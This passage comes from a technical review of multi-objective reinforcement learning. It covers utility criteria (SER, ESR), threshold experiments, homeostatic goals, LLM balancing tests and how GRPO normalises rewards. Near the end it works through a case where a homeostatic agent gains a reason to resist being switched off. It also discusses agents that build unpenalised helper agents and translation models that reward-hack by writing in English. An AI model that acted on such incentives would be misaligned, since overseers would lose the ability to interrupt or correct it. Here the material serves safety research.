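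Exploration caused this, because MOSS counted episodes in which the agent tried a risky route just to learn about it, and some of these never reached B. For the direct route back to meet the 88 per cent threshold, the ship would have to reach B in about 98 per cent of episodes, and exploration kept the figure below that. MOSS therefore rejected the direct route back in both versions, so its success in the original task is weak evidence that it optimises SER. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) also describes a version with separate phases for learning and for gathering statistics, the second of which used only the agent's current policy, without exploration. It reports that this didn't solve the problem either.

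The most drastic fix removes the choice at B. The agent commits to one of the nine complete policies at the start of each episode and learns the average return of each. Choosing between these averages is what SER requires, but only 14 of the 20 runs ended with the best policy.

### Noisy estimates near a threshold

The other six runs failed because of noise. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, an estimate moves 1 per cent of the way towards each new outcome, so it never settles. For a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The threshold is 2 points below the true value, so the agent will often wrongly reject the policy. In one run, the estimate for a policy that completes 81 per cent of missions passed the threshold twice because of lucky episodes.

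With a single reward or a weighted sum, a small error in the estimates can only lead the agent to an option that is nearly as good. A small error can lead it to a much worse option when there is a threshold, because two options on either side of the threshold can have very different rewards.

Ding and colleagues removed most of the noise by lowering the learning rate steadily to zero during training.

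| Method | Task | Best policy found, constant rate | Best policy found, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty for failure | Original routes | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Penalty for failure | Extra state | 0 of 20 | – |
| MOSS | Original | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| MOSS | Time costs swapped | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Whole-policy choice | Original | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

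Without noise, the baseline did worse and ended with the reverse policy in all 20 runs, because its one earlier success had been due to chance. A falling learning rate therefore stabilises the estimates, but it also makes a learner with the wrong objective consistently learn the wrong policy.

Choosing between whole policies fixes both problems, but it is practical only in tiny tasks. With ten states and four actions, there are more than a million policies to try. Ding and colleagues suggest policy-gradient methods as the next step because they adjust the policy as a whole. These methods may also need changes, because most of them learn randomised policies and because the SER gradient depends on the slope of the utility function, which is zero everywhere except at the jump when the utility is a threshold.

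Estimates can also be wrong for reasons other than noise. Some thresholded methods learn the value of each objective as if the agent would pursue only that objective. If the next state offers a choice between (10,0) and (0,10), they estimate its value as (10,10), which no action provides. In *gTLO*, Dornheim (2022) found that this error badly harmed learning when one neural network handled many thresholds. Dornheim's correction considers only next actions that meet the thresholds, if there are any. The Space Traders baseline avoids the error by assuming the same next action for both objectives.

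### Agents that adapt to the user's utility

According to the theory, an ESR agent may need to know its accrued reward. *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns* (Malerba and Mannion, 2021) tested how much this matters for "tunable" agents, which receive a description of the user's utility function as an input and should adapt to it. The agent has up to 30 steps to collect coloured items on an 8-by-8 grid, while a second agent follows a fixed rule and takes the red ones. The reward vector has six parts: time, collisions with walls, the number of items the agent collects in each of three colours, and the number of red items the other agent takes.

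Malerba and Mannion used four families of utility functions:

- Weighted sums.
- Thresholds, where an objective counts only once it reaches a minimum.
- Caps, where an objective stops counting after a maximum.
- Targets, which reward progress towards a chosen combination of objectives.

The experiments used agents with and without accrued reward as an input, and neural networks of four sizes. There were six runs of each combination and 192 agents in total. All the agents learned from the increase in utility at each step, which is the right reward for ESR.

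Giving agents their accrued reward as an input helped less than the theory might suggest. It raised the average utility in seven of the 12 comparisons with non-linear utilities and lowered it in the other five. With thresholds, for example, the average rose from 4.9 to 9.0 for the smallest network but fell from 12.9 to 11.6 for the largest. Malerba and Mannion suggest that agents without this input could make up for it. Every episode starts with the same number of items of each colour, so an agent can work out much of its accrued reward from which items are gone. This makes the task a weak test of whether agents need to track accrued reward.

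Network size made a bigger difference. Without accrued reward as an input, the average for weighted sums rose from 12.8 with the smallest network to 24.3 with the largest, while the average for targets fell from 16.9 to 0.5. Malerba and Mannion report that large networks with non-linear utilities tended to get stuck in poor policies, and think more tuning might solve this. Agents also did worse on a simple utility if they had trained on a harder family. A weighted sum is a threshold utility whose thresholds are all zero, but agents with the largest network averaged only 13.9 on weighted sums after training on threshold utilities, compared with 24.3 after training on weighted sums.

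Malerba and Mannion didn't know the best policy for each utility, so they pooled the outcomes of all agents on one fixed layout and kept those that no other outcome beat on every objective. The largest agents trained on caps reached one of these outcomes in 28 per cent of episodes, compared with 18 per cent for those trained on weighted sums. But the outcome they reached was the best known one for the current utility in only 33 per cent of those cases, compared with 64 per cent for weighted sums. With both kinds of utility, roughly one episode in ten ended with the best known outcome.

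### Predicting utility instead of rewards

Two later methods for ESR add a critic to Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG). The critic predicts how an episode will turn out, so that the update can reflect whether the episode went better than expected. The critic in MOCAC predicts a probability for each of many possible return vectors. The utility actor-critic that Peng and colleagues proposed in 2025 predicts a single number, the expected final utility given the current state and accrued reward.

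One experiment compared the utility actor-critic, MOCAC and EUPG in LadderWorld, which has two parallel rails joined by rungs. A step forward on the top rail earns (1,0) and a step forward on the bottom rail earns (0,1). Crossing between rails brings a small penalty on both objectives, and actions sometimes have the wrong effect. The utility is the smaller of the two totals, with the first total doubled in some tests, so the agent has to spend time on both rails. The utility actor-critic did best. MOCAC improved quickly at first but then stopped improving and finished last, while EUPG learned slowly and overtook it.

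The most informative test used a policy with one adjustable number, which sets how unbalanced the totals may become before the agent crosses. This let Peng and colleagues estimate the best setting directly by running 500 episodes for each value. On a ladder of length 60, where each action worked 75 per cent of the time, the best utility was about 20. EUPG and the utility actor-critic both reached it, but the utility actor-critic needed fewer episodes. This suggests that EUPG's weakness is slow learning rather than a wrong objective.

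The advantage over MOCAC is less certain. In another task, Fishwood, the agent has 13 steps to gather fish and wood, and each fish counts only if the agent also has two pieces of wood for it. The utility actor-critic averaged about 1.4 and MOCAC about 1.3, but MOCAC's developers had reported 1.4. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning and argue that their method is easier to tune. If each step allows one attempt, which succeeds 25 per cent of the time for fish and 65 per cent for wood, no policy can average more than about 1.84. The true maximum is lower because of bad luck and leftover wood, and the task is short enough to compute it exactly.

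### Scheduling workers around a toxin

In the toxic-exposure problem of Mertens and colleagues, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks each day for 30 days. A worker's daily dose of a toxic substance is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random noise. The average doses, before noise, are as follows.

| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
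|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 (skill 0.6) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.2) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

If $d_i$ is worker $i$'s dose in a day and $D_i$ the total for the month, the utilities are

$$u_{\text{day}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.5(d_i - 25)}}, \qquad u_{\text{month}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.02(D_i - 400)}}.$$

Each worker contributes almost 1 at low doses, 0.5 at the limit of 25 a day or 400 a month, and almost 0 at high doses. RSR adds up the daily utility. ESR applies the monthly utility to each month and averages the results, while SER applies it to the average month. The combined criterion multiplies all three, but averages the daily utility over the month instead of adding it up.

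Mertens and colleagues trained a different algorithm for each criterion, with three runs of each, and got four different policies:

- RSR mostly kept the workers on the tasks that suited their skills.
- ESR rotated the workers and kept all three near 400 for the month, although they sometimes exceeded the daily limit.
- SER rotated workers 1 and 2 to keep them below 400, at the expense of worker 3.
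- The combined criterion put worker 3 on the most toxic task even more often than SER did.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that three workers cannot do the tasks safely, and that the employer needs more staff or better protection. A simple calculation supports this. Ignoring noise, the tasks have a total toxicity of 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. Within a monthly limit of 400, the workers can handle 1,600, 1,000 and 500 of this, or only 3,100 in total, so no schedule can keep all three within the limit on average.

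The experiment is less convincing as evidence of what each criterion requires. Mertens and colleagues don't report the best possible policies, but the formulas give the utility of simple schedules if we again ignore noise.

| Schedule for the whole month | Monthly doses of workers 1, 2 and 3 | Average daily utility | Monthly utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers 1, 2, 3 on tasks 1, 2, 3 | 525, 300, 240 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
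| Workers 1, 2, 3 on tasks 2, 3, 1 | 187.5, 120, 1,680 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |

The policy that Mertens and colleagues obtained for ESR keeps everyone near 400, which gives a monthly utility of about 1.5. Both schedules in the table do better, so this policy was not the best one for ESR. Sacrificing worker 3 scores well under both ESR and SER, so the difference between the policies learned for ESR and SER probably came from the algorithms. Under the combined criterion, matching tasks to skills also scores higher than sacrificing worker 3, and a rough allowance for noise narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. The algorithm used for the combined criterion, which makes random changes to a policy and moves towards those that score well, seems to have settled on an inferior policy.

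The difference between daily and monthly harm doesn't depend on the algorithms. Matching tasks to skills is best for the daily utility, but it gives worker 1 a monthly dose of 525. Mertens and colleagues describe the workers as safe under the RSR and ESR policies, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

### What better algorithms can fix

These tasks have few states, and the researchers wrote the utility functions themselves. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley used Space Traders to expose a weakness, so we can't use the baseline's success in one run out of 20 to estimate how often value-based methods fail elsewhere. Most of the failures were also specific to particular algorithms. A falling learning rate removed the noise in Space Traders and a better critic sped up learning in LadderWorld, but no method here solved the SER problem in a way that would work in larger tasks.

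Even a perfect ESR learner would have abandoned the rotation policy and left worker 3 with most of the toxic work. The monthly utility adds up the three workers' scores, and the total is higher when two workers are very safe than when all three are near the limit. An employer who wants to protect everyone would need a different utility, such as the score of the worst-off worker. The best schedule would then give each worker about 406 a month, which is still slightly over the limit.

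## Experiments with goals that can be overshot

In the toxic-exposure problem, a lower dose was never worse for a worker. Other goals have a target, and overshooting it does as much harm as undershooting it. One example is body temperature, which the body keeps steady through a process called homeostasis. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, expects agents that simply maximise to fail at such goals. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, found failures in language models too, and think the two kinds of system may partly share a weakness. They are concerned about runaway behaviour, in which an agent pushes one quantity far past any useful level and neglects everything else.

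### Targets and diminishing returns

Suppose the target for some level $x$ is 5 and the utility at each step is $-(x-5)^2$. Holding the level at 5 for two steps gives a total of 0. One step at 0 and one at 10 give $-25-25=-50$, although the average level is also 5. Applying the utility to the average level would score both at 0, so the user must again specify the period over which highs and lows may cancel. For example, a person can safely alternate between hunger and fullness over a day of three meals, but not over a week of fasting followed by a week of feasting.

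The other shape describes goals with no upper limit, such as money, where each extra unit is worth less than the last. For two such goals, the utility might be $\ln(1+x)+\ln(1+y)$. An agent with ten units to divide gets 2.40 from (10,0) and 3.58 from (5,5), so it should balance the two goals. A plain sum would give 10 however the units were divided.

Both utilities are concave, and concave utilities are the easiest non-linear ones to optimise under SER. An ordinary learner can also handle both if its state includes the right information. If the state includes the current level, $-(x-5)^2$ is a reward that depends on the state, and the Bellman equation holds unchanged. Diminishing returns require adding the totals so far to the state, as is usual for ESR.

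Without that information, an agent does badly even at an easy task. Suppose the level starts at its target of 5, eating raises it by 1 and waiting lowers it by 1. An agent that sees the level can alternate between 5 and 6, for a total penalty of 50 over 100 steps. An agent that has no memory and can't see the level does best by flipping a fair coin at every step. Its average squared distance from the target after $t$ steps is $t$, so its total penalty averages 5,050. The higher penalty comes only from not seeing the level, though an observer might blame the shape of the utility.

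### Soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, trained agents on several concave utilities. Strict maximin attends only to the worst objective. The soft version passes every objective through a concave function and adds up the results, so the worst objective matters most but the others still count. The function that did best in their tests, which they call SFELLA, is

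$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0,\\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Gains count logarithmically and losses exponentially, which makes the agent extremely averse to losses. The formula determines how large a gain on one objective must be to make up for a loss on another.

| Loss on one objective | Gain needed on the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 594 |
| 3 | about 194 million |

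Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a thresholded method, which first brings a safety objective up to a minimum and then maximises performance. SFELLA learned faster on three of four tasks and performed equally well by the end of training. Reinforcement learners can therefore learn with at least one utility function that has diminishing returns. The result is less relevant to targets that can be overshot, because SFELLA always increases.

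Another of their utilities, SEBA, does cover targets. It adds up the performance objectives and subtracts the square of each safety violation. A violation can be the distance from a set-point, such as the best temperature. A violation of 0.1 lowers the utility by only 0.01, so the agent will readily accept small violations for a little more performance. A violation of 10 lowers it by 100, but enough extra performance can offset that too, because performance counts linearly and has no limit.

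One reason to replace thresholds was decision paralysis. Smith and colleagues report that earlier thresholded agents sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of breaching the safety threshold was too high. They suggest that a smooth function might avoid this. It may help, but the SFELLA formula can also produce paralysis. An action that gains 20 on one objective and loses 2 on another has a utility of $3.04-6.39=-3.34$, while doing nothing has a utility of 0. If every useful action loses at least 2 on some objective and gains no more than 20 on another, the agent will do nothing. This need not be a fault if the agent then asks a person what to do, which Smith and colleagues mention as one way for a cautious agent to behave.

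The formula also depends heavily on units. If a designer halves the unit for both objectives, a loss of 1 becomes a loss of 2, and the gain needed to offset it rises from 4.6 to 297 in the old units. Smith and colleagues found SFELLA relatively robust to changes of scale in their tasks, but this calculation suggests that designers shouldn't rely on that robustness in other tasks.

The researchers also compared SFELLA with an older utility, MORE, which adds up $-e^{-x}$ over the objectives. The two did about equally well in a simple foraging task. When the researchers added a resource that couldn't be depleted, the agent trained on SFELLA collected more of it and gave up very little of the old one. This is because going from 5 units to 50 raises SFELLA's utility by 2.14 and MORE's by less than 0.01, so an agent trained on MORE has almost no reason to keep collecting.

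### Gridworlds with food, drink and gold

Pihlakas built eight main benchmarks in which an agent moves around a grid. Most add a difficulty to a simpler benchmark. In Food Homeostasis, the agent loses points when the food in its body falls below a lower threshold or rises above an upper one. Food-Drink Homeostasis adds a second need, and eating doesn't make up for thirst. Later versions add gold, which has no upper limit, and then silver, which the agent must balance against gold. In Food Sustainability, food grows back more slowly when little is left, and doesn't grow back if the agent eats it all. The agent trains on one set of random layouts and is tested on another, so it can't succeed just by memorising a map.

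Pihlakas and Kuriakose write only that the benchmark results may indicate weaknesses that reinforcement learners partly share with language models. A stronger published claim is that standard algorithms alone are poorly suited to these goals, and that adding imitation of good behaviour has not yet solved the benchmarks. Even if this claim is right, poor scores could have several causes.

One possible explanation is missing information. The agent observes its internal food and drink levels, so it isn't in the position of the coin-flipping agent above. But with diminishing returns on gold and silver, it also needs to know how much of each it has collected. Another possible explanation is too little training. An agent with a target has to learn that eating is good below the target and bad above it, while an agent that only maximises food can learn that eating is always good. Learning to respect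 a target takes more experience, particularly if the agent rarely gets full during training.

The stated utility could also be wrong. In Food Homeostasis, the agent gets points for eating and penalties for having too little or too much food. If the designer adds these up and the points for eating outweigh the penalty for having too much, the best policy is to eat past the threshold, and a learner that overeats is doing what the designer asked.

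To separate these causes, a researcher could train the same algorithm for the same time on a version of the map where more food is always better. If it fails there too, the problem is probably the map or the amount of training. If it fails only with a target, the researcher could train it for longer, and calculate the best possible score on a small grid to see how far short the algorithm falls. Hiding the internal levels would show how much the agent relies on them.

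Other researchers have used the same kind of goal. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) gave agents several internal levels, all visible to them and each with its own set-point. An agent that stayed where one resource was plentiful would let the others run down. As the title indicates, dividing the agent into modules helped, so success depends on both the learner's design and the utility. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) based its goal on the squared distance from a target energy level. Energy fell by 0.003 a step and a meal restored 0.1, so an agent that ate more than about once every 33 steps would gradually overshoot.

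These results don't show that every learning method will mishandle such goals. The convergence theorems for Q-learning also cover homeostatic utilities, as long as the levels are visible and take finitely many values. A thermostat can keep a temperature near its target without learning. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that control systems have the idea of "too much" built in. We don't yet know how often popular algorithms fail in larger tasks with realistic amounts of training.

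### Language models keeping numbers in balance

The experiments with language models don't use the map. At each of 100 steps, the model receives the current numbers and the rewards for its last action, then outputs one or two whole numbers. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran ten trials with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024.

| Task | What the model must do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
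| Sustainability | Harvest potatoes that grow back | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One target | Keep one level near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models sometimes pushed one level far too high |
| Diminishing returns | Divide up to ten units a step between two goals | Both models often put everything into one goal |

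The most extreme case came from GPT-4o mini with two targets of 100. Random changes move each level up or down, and the model can only add to a level, so it must wait when a level is too high. At first it did roughly that, but then it began adding to the second level when it was already too high. From step 31 the additions grew by 5 at a time (15, 20, 25, 30, 35), and by step 99 it was adding 325. The second level ended 10,978 above its target, while the first ended only 3 above.

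Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate kinds of failure rather than rank models. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety* that the models failed frequently with two targets, but a later plan for further experiments describes the flips as occasional. Some trials went well to the end, but models that went wrong usually didn't recover.

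The individual failures also differ greatly in how much utility they lose. In the task with diminishing returns, the totals start at 110 and 120 and the model can add 1,000 units in all, so the most balanced result is 615 of each. The next table compares three trials with that result. It gives the share of the available improvement that the model achieved under two possible utilities, the sum of the logarithms of the totals and the smaller total.

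| Trial | Final totals | Sum of logarithms | Smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, no hint | 1,076 and 154 | 75% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini, with hint | 125 and 1,105 | 70% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, with hint | 659 and 571 | over 99% | 91% |

The hint was a sentence about the benefit of balancing the totals. It improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still gave everything to one goal from step 6 onwards in the trial shown. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list the third trial among the failures because the model slightly favoured one goal, though this barely reduced the logarithmic utility. The first two trials were serious failures if the user cares about the smaller total, but much milder ones if she cares about the sum of the logarithms.

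### Optimising, or continuing a pattern?

Neither model had trained on these utilities. The researchers described the task in a prompt and reported the rewards as text, without updating the models' parameters. The failures therefore show how two trained models follow instructions over many steps, but not whether training on a concave utility would work. They also aren't examples of reward hacking, because the best action for the reward was the one the researchers wanted, and the models lost reward by overshooting.

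Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that developers train language models on weighted sums of rewards, which biases the models towards pursuing a single objective. This explanation fits the data poorly. In the task with diminishing returns, a plain sum gives every division of ten units the same score, so moving from (5,5) to (10,0) would not raise it. In the task with two targets, the supply was unlimited and the levels were independent, so a model maximising quantity could have requested a million units of both at once. GPT-4o mini instead raised its request for one by 5 at a time and kept the other close to its target.

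The logs better fit another of their explanations, that the models copy patterns in their own recent answers. In the failed trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini's first six answers were (5,5), (4,6), (3,7), (2,8), (1,9) and (0,10). It then repeated (0,10), the end of the sequence. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one trial by correcting an imbalance, shifting one unit at a time towards the smaller total. The totals were almost equal by step 7, at 149 and 151, but it kept shifting until it was putting everything into the first goal.

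The same pattern appeared in the potato task, which has only one resource to manage. GPT-4o mini settled into a repeating cycle of harvesting 2, 3 and 4 potatoes. Near the end of the trial, the stock returned to its maximum of 20 after every harvest, including the harvests of 4. Taking 4 every time would have given a third more food and followed the prompt's instruction to avoid swings.

Copying doesn't explain everything. With one target, both models waited when they needed to, and it isn't clear why adding a second, independent target would make copying so much more harmful. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider whether long, repetitive tasks push a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour, as stress or boredom might in a person. They treat all these explanations as hypotheses.

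Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposes testing this directly by showing the model only the current numbers and hiding its earlier answers. The current numbers are enough to choose the best action, so hiding the history removes only the pattern the model could copy. If the failures stop, copying was probably the cause, but if the model still adds to a level that is already far too high, something else is wrong. The plan also includes a score for how often and how early a model goes wrong, which would supply the missing failure rates.

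No one seems to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. The February 2026 revision of *BioBlue* still covers only the original two models. Results from small 2024 models are weak evidence about current ones, which might avoid the failures or fail differently on longer tasks.

### Homeostatic goals as a safety measure

The experiments are part of a larger research agenda. Pihlakas argues that developers should give agents several goals with targets, because an agent has less reason to take extreme actions when its goals can be satisfied. An agent that must balance many goals can't neglect most of them to maximise one. Supporters add that living things work this way, and that an agent whose needs are met can rest.

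Critics reply that setting a target doesn't limit an agent's effort. Suppose an agent wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, with utility $-(x-100)^2$, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will take them all. The expected utility is −100. A guard who cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent raises it to −10, and a fortress might raise it further. Because the agent can never be certain that the paperclips are safe, it always has a reason to reduce the risk further.

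A designer could penalise effort, so that the agent stops when the remaining risk is small. But the agent might then build a second agent without that penalty to do the work. Supporters answer that a well-designed agent has many goals and would consider the harm its helper did to them. They also regard an understanding of targets as necessary but not sufficient for safety. The first answer works only if the agent's goals include the things the helper would damage. Leaving out something important is the familiar problem of a badly stated utility.

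A badly set target for one need can also leave another need unmet, even if that need's target is correct. Suppose an agent has ten units to divide between two needs, each with a true target of 5. If the designer mistakenly sets the second target to 50, the agent minimises $(x-5)^2+(y-50)^2$ and gives all ten units to the second need. Supporters of homeostatic goals accept this risk and conclude that designers must set targets carefully as well as list the right goals.

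People could also exploit the agent. With a squared penalty, a need becomes more urgent the further its level is from the target, so anyone who can push a level far enough away can make the agent neglect everything else to restore it. Supporters hope that good calibration can make an agent cooperative without making it easy to manipulate. None of the three sets of experiments tested this against an opponent.

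Another hope is that homeostatic agents will accept being interrupted. This is plausible for a task that ends, such as making 100 paperclips for someone to collect, but less so for an agent that has to keep a level steady. If the level starts at its target and falls by 1 at every step while the agent is off, the squared-error penalties over ten steps add up to $1+4+\dots+100=385$. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off, and that reason gets stronger the longer it expects to be off.

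The objection from competition is harder to answer through agent design. If some developers build agents that stop at "enough" and others build agents that always seek more, the second kind may end up with most of the resources. Goals with diminishing returns help a little, since they still give an agent some reason to save and prepare for trouble. One sympathetic commentator sees homeostatic goals as a good design for agents of roughly human ability, and would rely on treaties and inspections to stop anyone from racing ahead to more powerful systems. Under that proposal, much of the safety would come from the treaties.

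## Experiments on language models trained with several rewards

The balancing tasks involved no training, but developers also train language models on several rewards. The model writes an answer, separate checks score it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) rewards a program for seven things, including following the required format, running without errors, passing every test and running faster than a reference solution. Other developers reward short answers, safe behaviour or answers that meet the criteria in a rubric, a written checklist that a second language model uses to mark them.

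Most obstacles to non-linear utilities don't arise when training language models. An episode is one answer, and all the rewards usually arrive when the answer is finished, so RSR and ESR are the same. A designer can apply any utility function to an answer's reward vector and pass the result to an ordinary algorithm. An SER goal, such as a limit on average length over many answers, still needs more than this. If the trained model disappoints the user, the likely causes are how the algorithm transforms the utility value and anything the user cares about that the value doesn't measure.

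### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the algorithm in most of these experiments. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a total reward $R_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

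Subtracting the mean compares each answer with the model's other attempts, which reduces noise without changing which policy is best. Dividing by the standard deviation can change which policy is best. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that in a group of two, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, apply this to summed rewards. Suppose an answer gets 1 for being correct and 1 for having the right format. A pair with totals of 0 and 1 then produces the same advantages as a pair with totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer in the second pair is both correct and properly formatted.

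With groups of two, GRPO discards the size of the difference between rewards, which can train the model to prefer an approach with a lower average reward. Suppose a cautious approach always earns 1, and a bold one earns 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The bold approach earns 4 on average, but when a group contains one answer of each kind, the cautious one earns more 60 per cent of the time, so GRPO trains the model to be cautious.

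This problem disappears in very large groups. Vojnovic and Yun show that the divisor then approaches the standard deviation of the model's rewards on that prompt. Since all answers to the prompt have the same divisor, the update points in the same direction as before, and training favours the bold approach. However, the divisor differs between prompts, so some prompts count for more than others. As the model settles on one answer, the standard deviation shrinks and the reward term grows, which weakens the penalty that developers often add to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

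### The effective objective for a pass-or-fail reward

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, we can work out exactly how prompts are reweighted. Let $p$ be the model's probability of success on a prompt. The ordinary policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big].$$

Subtracting the mean reward, $p$, leaves this unchanged, because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is $p(1-p)$. If the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to match the true values, GRPO's average update is therefore

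$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta \big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\big),$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The effective objective is thus the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, whereas the user stated the average of $p$.

The new objective gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always gets right. Raising the success rate on a prompt from 1 to 2 per cent, or from 98 to 99 per cent, counts about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent. In effect, GRPO applies a non-linear SER utility to each prompt, although the user asked for a linear one.

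Groups are small in practice, which weakens the effect. With eight answers per prompt, Davis and Recht's finite-group formula gives a prompt with a 1 per cent pass rate about 1.4 times the weight of one with a 50 per cent pass rate, compared with five times in the limit of large groups. With two answers, every prompt has the same weight and the objective is again $p$, because pass-or-fail rewards that differ always differ by the same amount. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to $p$.

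The division does more damage when the reward depends on chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models were trained to predict the probability of uncertain outcomes. Those trained with GRPO became extremely overconfident, while those trained without the division were well calibrated.

For example, suppose an event occurs 80 per cent of the time, the model's predictions are all close to 80 per cent, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Predicting one percentage point higher gains about 0.0125 if the event occurs and loses about 0.05 if it doesn't. These balance on average, since $0.8 \times 0.0125 = 0.2 \times 0.05$, so training doesn't push the predictions up or down. But if all the answers in a group are scored on the same outcome, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large. Higher predictions then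 earn the larger reward four times out of five, so the model drifts towards certainty.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tests the effect with a bonus for diverse answers. For groups of four, theory predicts a final balance between two answers of 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695. The division made much less difference on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions.

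### The reward that varies most

A different problem arises when a designer adds up rewards with different spreads. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The second reward almost completely determines the update, even if the user thinks the first is more important.

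The imbalance is already in the sum of the rewards before GRPO divides the advantages. Dividing every advantage in a group by the same number can't change a correlation, and Ichihara and colleagues derive the same expression for a version of GRPO without the division. If the user values a point of each reward equally, the reward that varies more should have more influence. But if she added the scores without considering their units, she stated the wrong utility.

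The utility seems to have been wrongly stated in the translation experiments of Ichihara and colleagues. They trained three models with about 3 billion parameters each to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an automatic accuracy score and an automatic readability score as the reward. GPT-4o mini then compared each model's translations with those it produced before this training. The results for Llama were as follows.

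| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Judge preferred it to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually by writing in English. Ichihara and colleagues call this reward hacking, and the translations were useless. But GRPO also achieved the highest sum of rewards with all three models, so it best optimised the objective the designers had stated. Ichihara and colleagues' own method, MO-GRPO, produced better translations by optimising a different objective.

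MO-GRPO subtracts each reward's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and adds up the results. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each then has the same influence. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which they estimated the means and standard deviations once, from older data, and kept them fixed during training. This also kept training from sacrificing accuracy, and the model scored only slightly worse than the one trained with MO-GRPO. Fixing the scales only changes the weights in a weighted sum, so a better linear utility would have prevented most of the problem.

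The other tasks are less informative. In a bandit task with 50 actions and three rewards, MO-GRPO found a good policy faster than GRPO. However, the same action was best on average for all three rewards, which differed mainly in how noisy they were, so the task tests how well a method handles noise but not how it trades off objectives.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' GDPO also normalises each reward separately, then rescales the summed advantages across the whole batch of prompts. In a group of two, an answer that scores higher on both rewards now gets twice the advantage of one that scores higher on one reward and ties on the other.

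Liu and colleagues say this preserves information that GRPO throws away, since GRPO treats different combinations of rewards alike if they have the same total. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same objection to fixed weighted sums in general. But a user who states a sum has said that she is indifferent between answers with equal totals, so treating them alike is a fault only if the sum doesn't reflect what she wants.

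*BalCapRL* (2026) shows that separate normalisation isn't faithful in this sense, but presents this as a benefit. Suppose four answers earn the reward vectors (1,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (0,0). The first three have the same total reward, but GDPO gives the first an advantage of 0.73 and the next two 0.42 each, before the rescaling across the batch. The first answer's advantage is higher because it alone earned the first reward, and separate normalisation gives rarer successes more weight. For pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, each reward contributes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$ to the objective instead of its success probability $p_k$.

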